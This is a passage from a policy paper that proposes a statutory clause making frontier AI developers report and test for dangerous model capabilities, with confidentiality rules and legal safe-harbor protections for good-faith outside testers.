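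The mildest remedy is a rule that filing a report does not count as an admission. The public loses little under this rule, and a developer's lawyers can more easily approve an early notice. But it does not remove the developer's fear of losing a product. The AI Incident Reporting Act goes further by preventing governments from using reports to regulate the developer. That seems too generous, because the center might learn about a grave danger and be unable to use the report to contain it. The illustrative clause keeps reports out of lawsuits but lets the government use them to protect the public.

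The duty to test matters most because it applies even to a developer that would rather not know the results. The other two rules support it. One prevents developers from using a skipped test as an excuse, and the other makes it less risky for them to test honestly.

### People outside the company

An outside tester can find what a developer missed or preferred not to look for, but may be punished for it. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage such research.

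Voluntary protection has improved since then. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a set of standard permissions and legal protections that companies can offer people who test their AI systems. CyberScoop reports that it covers research on AI safety as well as conventional security. It builds on a Justice Department policy, then four years old, of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law. But the safe harbor protects testers only at companies that choose to offer it, and companies with something to hide have the least reason to do so.

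A statute needs a definition of good faith, and existing policies already contain most of one. IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harming anyone and to use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. HackerOne excludes research done for extortion and looks to common practice among security researchers to settle borderline disputes. Common practice is less established among testers of dangerous capabilities, so the clause lists what they may not do. For example, they may not make dangerous materials, even to prove that a model's instructions work.

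Having more outside testers also means that more people know about a danger and could publish it. *Coordinated Disclosure* suggests giving them incentives to report privately. The clause does this by protecting testers who report to the developer or the center and keep dangerous instructions to themselves. After 90 days, they may publish a general account without losing that protection. The developer must also answer them within 30 days, because a tester who gets no reply is more likely to go public.

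Contracted testers need the same right to report to the center, because a company that disagrees with their findings could otherwise use a nondisclosure agreement to silence them. The center will receive some poor reports from the public, so *Coordinated Disclosure* proposes giving reliable reporters an electronic signature that moves their reports up the queue.

### The complete clause

The trigger:

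1. A frontier developer must report when it has information that gives it reason to believe that a model it has trained, whether or not it has released the model, has a dangerous capability. It need not report if it knows that the agency already has adequate information about that capability.
2. A dangerous capability is an ability to give help, or to act, in a way that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind listed in this statute.
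3. The developer must take account of deliberate misuse and of any tools that users could foreseeably connect to the model. It must disregard the model's safeguards, its usefulness and the absence of any known harm.
4. Help does not count if people could get substantially the same help from public sources other than AI models, or from the AI models and tools that were publicly available on 31 December 2023.
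5. The agency's information is adequate only if it covers substantially the same task, tools, scale and level of user skill.
6. A developer must also report when a model reaches a capability threshold in any version of the developer's published framework that was in force during the previous 12 months. Remaining below such a threshold is no defence under paragraph 1.

Recipient and deadlines:

7. The agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It must have the staff and secure facilities to repeat the tests that developers report.
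8. A developer has information once any employee or contractor who can appreciate its significance has it. The developer may take up to 14 days to check an uncertain result. If it is still uncertain after that, it must send a first notice and explain what it is checking.
9. The developer must send a first notice within 72 hours of meeting the standard in paragraph 1 or learning that a model has reached a threshold under paragraph 6. The limit is 24 hours if it has reason to believe that somebody is preparing to use the capability to cause serious harm. The notice must name the model, the kind of harm, whether outsiders have access, and a person to contact.
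10. Within 30 days of the first notice, the developer must report the task, tools, level of user skill, test methods, safeguards and all relevant results, with a dated account of what it knew.
11. Within seven days of learning that a report is materially wrong or incomplete, the developer must correct it.
12. A developer that reports late or omits a material fact is liable for up to $1 million for each day until it complies, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

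Secrecy:

13. Reports are confidential and exempt from public records laws. The agency may share them, under the same restrictions, with authorities that need them to reduce the danger.
14. The agency may tell other developers that a kind of capability exists and give them a safe way to test for it. It must not identify the reporting developer or share its trade secrets.
15. The agency must publish yearly figures on reports and its responses. It must publish a summary of each report after 12 months, unless it finds in writing that a summary would materially help somebody cause serious harm. It must review that finding every year.

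Testing:

16. A developer must test each model for dangerous capabilities before release and every six months while the model is available. It must also test within 30 days of receiving credible evidence of a new way to draw out such a capability. The agency may test any released model itself.
17. If a developer skips a required test or ignores a specific warning, the agency will presume that it knows what the test or a reasonable inquiry would have revealed.
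18. A report does not admit fault or danger, and nobody may use it as evidence against the developer in a lawsuit over harm. The government may use it to protect the public and to enforce this clause.

Outside testers:

19. No developer may sue, ban or otherwise penalise a person for testing a model in good faith or for reporting the results to the developer or the agency. No contract or terms of service may prevent such testing of a released model, or such a report about any model.
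20. A person acts in good faith if they take care to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve safety. They must not demand payment for silence, make dangerous materials or publish instructions that could materially help an attacker. They must wait 90 days after reporting before they publish a general account.
21. A developer must give an outside tester a reasoned answer within 30 days of receiving a report.
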